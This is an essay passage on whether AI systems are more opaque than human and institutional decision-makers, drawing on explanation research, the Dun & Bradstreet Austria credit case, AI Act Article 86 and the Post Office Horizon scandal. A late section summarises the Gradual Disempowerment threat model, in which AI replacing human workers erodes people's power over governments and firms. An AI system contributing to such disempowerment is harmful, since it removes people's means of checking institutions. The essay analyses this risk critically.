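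Some evidence suggests that giving reasons changes people in this way. Strandberg and colleagues told people that they had expressed a political opinion opposite to their real one. Many accepted this, and their opinions were still changed a week later, especially among those who had argued for the new view. This makes people more predictable, but it also holds them to an opinion that an experimenter invented. Peters's contrast is also weaker for language models. A chatbot's earlier answers are part of the text it works from, so a reason it has given can influence what it writes later in the same conversation.

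### Experts and the institutions behind them

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks that experts are a better comparison for AI than people whose explanations others can follow. A patient may be unable to follow her doctor's reasoning without years of medical training, but she can reasonably accept the diagnosis. Ross argues that this is because institutions check that doctors are competent and can take away their licences, not because she understands the doctor or has faith in his moral goodness.

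Ross adapts Hardwig's account of when it is reasonable to defer to an expert. She argues that people should consider using opaque AI for an important task only if neither humans nor a transparent program has done it on the same scale, and no transparent program could do it as well. They must also be unable to explain the system in the time available, not just unwilling to pay for the work. Then they should weigh the benefits of success against the harms of failing and of not doing the task at all. She thinks many existing uses of opaque AI may not meet these conditions. But refusing to use it to predict extreme weather, for example, could also harm people.

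Certifying the AI is harder. Ross notes that people trust medical boards partly because medicine has a long record of success, and AI has no comparable history. She tentatively suggests that the number of times a network has gone through its training data might stand in for the passage of time. This seems a poor substitute, because a network that goes through the same data thirty times meets nothing new, whereas a doctor who has practised for thirty years has met new diseases and seen some of her treatments fail.

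Her other suggestion is to build several systems with different designs and training data and see whether they agree, much as patients seek a second opinion. Agreement is good evidence only if the systems don't make the same mistakes. The rating agencies agreed about many mortgage securities in 2006, but they had relied on similar data and assumptions.

Comparing AI with experts therefore also means comparing it with institutions, and few patients could explain how a medical board tests doctors. Comparing AI with a whole institution changes the argument about human opacity in a more important way, because a court's decision can be easier to understand than the mind of the judge who made it. Her published reasons may not be what moved her, but lower courts have to follow them and other lawyers can criticise them. If a judge rules for a tenant because she likes him but writes that his landlord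 gave too little notice, the next tenant given too little notice can rely on her judgment. The institution enforces the kind of commitment that Peters described, even if the judge has forgotten the case.

Zerilli and colleagues doubt that institutions help this much. They cite research suggesting that prejudicial news coverage affects judges about as much as jurors, and they point out that appeals are limited. They also cite an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues (1978) on people queuing to use a photocopier at a New York university, but its full results support their argument less than Zerilli and colleagues suggest. Langer's team approached 120 people and asked to go first. When the request was to copy five pages, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 93% agreed when given the empty reason that the person had to make copies. For twenty pages, 24% agreed with or without the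 empty reason, but 42% agreed when told that the person was in a rush. People paid more attention to the quality of a reason when agreeing meant a longer wait.

An institution can also be opaque in ways that its members are not. In *The One and the Many* (1993), Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager discussed courts in which several judges vote. Suppose a claimant wins only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it:

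| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Should the claimant win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote only on the result, the claimant loses, even though a majority thinks there was a valid contract and a different majority thinks the defendant broke it. Each judge can give an honest and coherent explanation, but the court as a whole can't. Still, anyone who reads the three opinions can see how this happened, whereas reading what each unit of a large neural network does doesn't show how the network reached its output.

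### The feeling of understanding

People's opinions about whether humans or machines are easier to understand are poor evidence, because people overrate their understanding of many things. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil began by asking 16 graduate students at Yale to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. The students lowered their ratings after trying to write a step-by-step explanation of how some of the devices worked, and again after questions such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In later studies they found that the illusion was much weaker, or absent, for things like film plots.

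Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) found the same illusion about public policy in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. They asked 198 Americans about policies such as a flat tax and a trading system for carbon emissions. After trying to explain in detail how the policies would work, people said they understood them less well than they had thought. Their views also became more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated two of the paper's later experiments with 1,054 people in total. Explaining a policy again lowered people's ratings of their understanding, but it didn't make their opinions more moderate. The evidence for the illusion therefore looks stronger than the evidence that it supports extreme views.

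Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge's *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021) reports five experiments, with 2,699 people, on whether the illusion is stronger for human decision-makers than for AI. Participants overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions and believed they understood doctors better than algorithms. This made them less willing to use medical AI.

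Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, ran three experiments with about 400 people each, recruited through Amazon's website for small paid tasks. One was about judging whether a defendant would reoffend, another about assessing job applicants from video interviews, and the last about diagnosing disease from scans. Each person considered either a human or an algorithm doing the task. Half of them rated their understanding from 1 to 7 straight away, while the others first had to explain how the human or the algorithm reached a decision. The average ratings were:

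| Task | Human, no explanation first | Algorithm, no explanation first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a defendant | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing applicants | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Reading scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who had to explain first gave lower ratings for both, but the difference was much larger for the humans. For judges, the gap between human and algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. For recruiters, it shrank by just over half, to 0.80.

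Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens partly because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person would make it the same way. To test this, they told some of another 400 people that ordinary people find it easy to predict reoffending, and told the rest that it is very difficult. Everyone rated how well they understood a judge's or an algorithm's decisions before and after trying to explain them. When people had heard that prediction was easy, their ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. When they had heard that it was difficult, their ratings fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, but this gap between judge and algorithm could easily be due to chance.

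In a further experiment, people listed what made them different from a radiologist before rating how well they understood one. This reduced their illusion of understanding the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36. Listing their differences from an algorithm had no clear effect on their illusion of understanding the algorithm.

The illusion affects how much transparency people demand. In *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi and colleagues describe experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. In another experiment, illusory understanding made people trust human decisions more. They suggest that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people may harm society. The British Psychological Society replied in its digest of the research that this argument depends on clear evidence that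 the algorithms are more accurate at the task in question.

Companies could also create an illusion of understanding AI. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm better if they believed they could look up an explanation, even when they hadn't read it. This could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A firm might make its AI feel easier to understand just by putting an explanation on its website, even if nobody read it.

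The experiments give good evidence that some of the difference people feel between human and artificial decision-makers is an illusion. They can't show whether there is also a real difference, because participants rated their own understanding and nobody checked those ratings against how judges or algorithms actually decide. A participant who lowers her rating from 5 to 3 has learned that she can't explain what a judge does, but the judge might be able to. Imagining oneself in another person's place can also help predict what that person will do. Someone who would be lenient with a frightened first offender may correctly guess that a judge would be too, even if neither could say exactly why, but she has no similar way to guess what a neural network will do.

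A better test would give people explanations from judges and from AI systems, ask them to predict decisions in new cases, and count how often they are right. Peters wrote that he knew of no study comparing human and AI explanations this way. Such a study would have to include lawyers and engineers as well as ordinary people, because someone who wants to challenge a decision can ask an expert for help.

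## Whether those affected can question, correct or leave the system

Expert help is of little use to someone who has no right to an answer. Courts, banks and tax offices often have to give reasons for their decisions, and their staff can object, correct a mistake or resign. Some people think this makes relying on an institution different from relying on an AI system. But an institution can fail to give the reasons it is required to give, and its staff can keep quiet about mistakes they notice.

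### A right to an explanation

In 2009 Washington, D.C. brought in a model called IMPACT to improve its schools by identifying poor teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs because of it could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, who taught maths, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares these teachers with Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who is arrested and eventually executed without ever being told the charge.

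Josef K. lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. He has no say in the rules, can't plan his life to comply with them, and can't get mistakes corrected. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, and accepts that such a limit needs justifying. To be justified, a right to an explanation must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and not burden anyone too much.

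She thinks the interest is important enough wherever an institution is hierarchical and people can't reasonably avoid it, including private firms that control things people need, such as jobs and credit. People at the top of a hierarchy can make rules for bad reasons, and knowledge of how the rules work is spread among the staff, so outsiders can't easily find out what happened to them.

Vredenburgh argues that people need to know the rule behind a decision and the reasons for it. One objection is that they only need evidence that something has gone wrong. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none, though he was qualified for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test that the employers used. About a year and a half earlier, doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer,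 suspected discrimination and complained to the federal agency that deals with it. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer, and that they could know their score without knowing what the employer thought it measured or why using it might be wrong.

People who want to challenge a decision don't usually need to know a particular official's motives. Vredenburgh's example is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the program took each person's annual income and spread it evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns A$26,000 in six months and claims benefits for the other six. The program treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights (Vredenburgh's version has 24) and sends her a demand for money she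 doesn't owe. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people like her could show that their debts were wrong without knowing how their own cases had been processed.

The main difficulty is providing useful explanations at a reasonable cost. A simple explanation may be too inaccurate to use, an accurate one may be too complicated, and a personal one for everybody would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers give the general rules and that people have free experts to help them apply those rules. Caseworkers already did this in welfare offices. When Indiana tried automating welfare eligibility decisions, applicants received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ring to ask which signature was missing.

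A large neural network may have no general rule that anyone can state accurately. In that case, Vredenburgh would let what is at stake determine whether an institution may use it. If the institution hands out punishments or things people are entitled to, she would forbid it to use a procedure that gives them no chance to learn how to comply. If it hands out benefits people compete for, a rough explanation may be enough, as long as it leaves the competitors on an equal footing.

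Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide what the moral arguments for explanation require. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Outcomes would show whether a lender refuses too many good borrowers. But a good overall record doesn't help a borrower refused by mistake, because she can't tell that her refusal was a mistake.

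### Explanations owed to the public

Vredenburgh argues that the person affected has the right to an explanation. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people who govern with opaque systems owe explanations mainly to the whole political community. He counts anyone who sets, applies and enforces an institution's norms as governing, so a social media company governs when it decides which posts to remove. In his view, those who govern must use their power for good, keep within its proper limits and have the right to use it, so people may have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

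Lazar argues that power exercised in secret can't meet these conditions. He imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter wardens at random, tells only the people chosen, and keeps no record. One of them then orders a passer-by to pick up litter she didn't drop. She has no way to tell whether he is a warden or a busybody, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority over her. He concludes that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether those who govern them are doing so properly.

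This doesn't require an explanation of every decision, as long as citizens can get one when they ask. Nor do they need to understand a network's weights. Lazar wants them to be able to find out:

- which rules the system applies, and whether anyone changed the rules to suit the computer
- what data its makers trained it on
- whether it treats similar cases alike
- whether a tiny change in the data would reverse the result
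- which people are responsible for it.

Lazar answers the argument that people are opaque too by pointing out that an official can answer most of these questions about her office without examining her private motives. A company can also answer most of them about a neural network.

Lazar also wants communities to know the reasons for decisions that officials make in their name. Someone who lives by her horoscope might happen to do very well, but he thinks she controls her life less than a person who makes the same choices and knows why they are right. He thinks a community that relies on models even scientists can't understand is in the same position. So is a community whose courts enforce an old law after everyone has forgotten what it was for.

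Neither Lazar's argument nor Vredenburgh's depends on anything special about AI, and Vredenburgh says explicitly that hers doesn't. Neither argument applies to every institution. When the price of tin rises, nobody is governing the food canner or owes him a reason. English juries can send people to prison without giving reasons, although the trial is public and the judge tells the jury what the law is.

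### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A case from Austria shows how much work it can take to get an explanation even when the law requires one. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by another firm, Dun & Bradstreet.

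The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to provide this information. D&B went to court, claiming that its method was a trade secret. D&B had told her that it gave some of her social and demographic data equal weight. According to heise online's *ECJ*, the data it disclosed also showed that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

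In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled in CK's favour, and the ruling became final. D&B disclosed nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had already done enough, so CK had to sue again. This time the court appointed an expert to work out what D&B would have to tell her. The expert's list was:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
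- the formula that turned the factors into a score
- the value that D&B had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data would get the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to supply scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. Without other cases to compare, she couldn't have checked whether D&B's account was true.

The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required, and the Court answered on 27 February 2025. According to its press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), D&B must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used and how. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Simply handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. A&O Shearman's *CJEU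 issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that a detailed description of every step would not be enough either.

If D&B thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which will decide how much CK may see. Austria could not keep a law that normally put trade secrets first. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the judgment recognises a right to an explanation under the GDPR, which some lawyers had denied existed. The Court of Justice doesn't settle the dispute itself, so the case went back to Vienna more than five years after CK had won.

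The expert's list suggests that D&B used a fairly ordinary scoring formula that its own staff could have explained, so CK's problem was secrecy. A company using a large neural network could rerun it with different data to tell her how her score would have changed, but might not be able to state the principles the network actually applied. The Court didn't have to decide what would happen in that case.

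The GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision applies only to automated decisions. If a clerk had read CK's file and refused her, this part of the law wouldn't have entitled her to know why.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a further right to an explanation. Someone can ask an organisation that used a "high-risk" AI system what part the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on her, and she must believe it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

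It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the amendments postpone the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit, until 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponed requirements are in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and warns against assuming that every other deadline has moved too.

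Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement doesn't seem to cover it. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III, Section 1, which has been postponed. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can ask for an explanation under Article 86 before then. A customer could reply that the EU would have postponed Article 86 too if it had meant to delay it. In the meantime, someone in CK's position can still use the GDPR.

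### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office defended a faulty accounting system, Horizon, against thousands of its own branch managers. It began installing Horizon in 1999. The system came from the computer company Fujitsu and was ordinary software written by programmers, with no neural network. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. If a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office usually told the subpostmaster to make up the difference.

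Some of this money had never been missing. In October 2015, a subpostmaster took £8,000 in cash to a small branch and recorded its arrival. When the screen froze, she kept pressing Enter. Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

According to the first volume of the public inquiry's final report, which the retired judge Wyn Williams published in July 2025, courts convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon's figures, and about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. At least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened, and at least 59 considered suicide. Williams found that some Post Office employees had known, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office kept claiming that its data was always accurate.

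Subpostmasters who rang the helpline often heard that nobody else was having problems. In the autumn of 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug that had affected dozens of branches. They wrote in their notes that people might lose confidence in Horizon if they found out, and that the news could affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing its figures. English courts also presumed that computers worked properly unless there was evidence that they didn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had most of that evidence.

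In 2019 Alan Bates and 554 other claimants finally proved in the High Court that Horizon had been unreliable. Their expert had studied the error logs that Fujitsu's engineers had kept for years. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds more at once.

Horizon shows that people who depend on a system may not benefit from others being able to explain it. The Fujitsu engineers' knowledge did not help the subpostmasters until a court made Fujitsu hand over the logs, which allowed the claimants to show what had gone wrong. If a neural network had kept the accounts, the logs might have listed thousands of wrong balances that no one could explain.

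### People who can refuse

Some insiders spoke up about Horizon. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC in 2015 that the company's staff could change a branch's accounts from their own office, which the Post Office had denied. Because an institution needs people to do its work, those people have some power to expose it or stop working for it.

This power can defeat a government. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a group of army officers seized power in Berlin. Many civil servants refused to work for them, the central bank wouldn't pay out money without an authorised signature, and a general strike shut the city down. Kapp gave up within five days.

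*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and one that needs soldiers has to consider whether they will fire on a crowd. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, these reasons disappear. Competition will push firms and governments to switch to AI even if nobody wants the overall result.

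On this account, voting may not protect people for long, even if no AI system rebels, because companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

The historical evidence only partly supports this argument. Plantations in the American South depended entirely on enslaved workers but did not serve their interests. Being necessary gives people power only if they can safely stop working. Oil-rich states are a more direct test, because their governments can fund themselves from oil and depend less on taxpayers. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian.

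People who can refuse often don't. Government lawyers in Australia advised in 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging incomes in this way didn't fit the law, but the scheme ran until 2019. People may also not realise there is anything to refuse, because they are often wrong about how their own institutions work. Anyone defending the argument has to say that a few refusals can be enough, as when Roll spoke in public about Horizon although most Fujitsu employees never did.

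An AI system might also refuse. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, notes that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed many people's help, and asks Claude to refuse such help as a soldier or an official might. A model that reliably refused would be harder to bribe or frighten than a person. But someone like Kapp would have had to win over thousands of officials, each with their own opinions, whereas whoever can retrain a model can change all its copies at once, because they have the same weights.

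The argument from participation is serious, but it is about replacing people rather than about opacity. A robot soldier that obeyed every order would worry Kulveit and colleagues just as much if anyone could read its program. An officer who gets advice from an opaque network can still refuse to shoot. The danger grows with the number of people an institution replaces.

### Leaving

People who can't change a system may be able to leave it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that leaving can make complaints less effective. Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by lorry instead. Hirschman thought this was partly because the customers who would have complained most had already switched to lorries.

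Whether someone can leave an AI system depends on her role in Danzig's sense. A user who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another much more easily than she can give up her country's currency. CK was a subject, so she had no contract with D&B to cancel, and the next phone company might have bought the same score. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that the main danger of arbitrary decisions by algorithms is that many organizations may use the same algorithm. One employer with an arbitrary hiring rule does an applicant little harm, because others will have different rules. If they all use the same software, its rule can shut her out of a whole line of work.

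Governments can prevent people from being trapped by a single AI system by making sure that lenders and employers don't all use the same one. Institutions can trap people just as effectively without AI. The subpostmasters could have resigned, but many had put their savings into a shop attached to the branch, and the Post Office would still have pursued them for the money it said they owed.

### Trusting the institutions around the system

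Some writers think that people who can't understand an AI system should look for reasons to trust the institutions around it. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, start with a car owner who can't tell whether her mechanic is doing repairs she doesn't need. If she had to watch everything he did, she might as well do the job herself. An algorithm's maker may have designed it to favour the company, even though the algorithm itself has no motive to cheat her.

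Dowding and Taylor note that auditors could see all of an algorithm's code and data, whereas nobody can see everything in a mechanic's mind. That access helps with simple programs, but auditors might not understand what they saw in a large neural network. Dowding and Taylor therefore want institutions to produce reliable information and judgements about AI systems, so that people can choose reasonably between them or decide not to use one.

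This proposal suits a customer choosing an app. Dowding and Taylor deliberately leave out people who have no say in whether anyone uses an algorithm, such as residents of an area police target because of biased crime data. CK and the subpostmasters had no say either.

In *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, Herrera and Calderón (2025) propose first removing avoidable opacity, such as missing documents and badly written notices, then limiting the effects of any that remains, and finally having people trust the institutions that oversee the system. In one of their imagined examples, a welfare agency sends automated refusals without reasons. After an independent audit, it starts giving the reason for each refusal, the rule behind it and a way to appeal. In another, a hospital uses a network that nobody can interpret to examine chest X-rays, but doesn't let it work alone, and patients can ask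 to see a doctor.

Herrera and Calderón call honest opacity with this kind of oversight "an institutional achievement". They compare it to vaccines, which people can trust without knowing any biochemistry. But that trust depends on experts who do know the biochemistry, as well as on trials. The overseers of a network that nobody can interpret have to rely much more on trials.

Oversight can fail even for a system that experts can understand, as it did with Horizon. The subpostmasters had a helpline, investigators and the courts, but the Post Office ran the helpline, employed the investigators and brought many of the prosecutions, so a complaint about Horizon usually went to people who had an interest in rejecting it. CK's regulator and the court's expert were independent of D&B, but she still didn't get her explanation, even after she won a final judgment.

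An independent reviewer also needs some way to tell whether a decision was wrong. If a network gets a branch's accounts wrong, she can find out by counting the cash. Lazar gives a harder example, in which a judge keeps a defendant in jail until his trial because a program predicts that he will probably be arrested again if released. A reviewer can check whether the program had the right facts about him and how often it has been right about people whom judges released, but she can't find out what he would have done if released.
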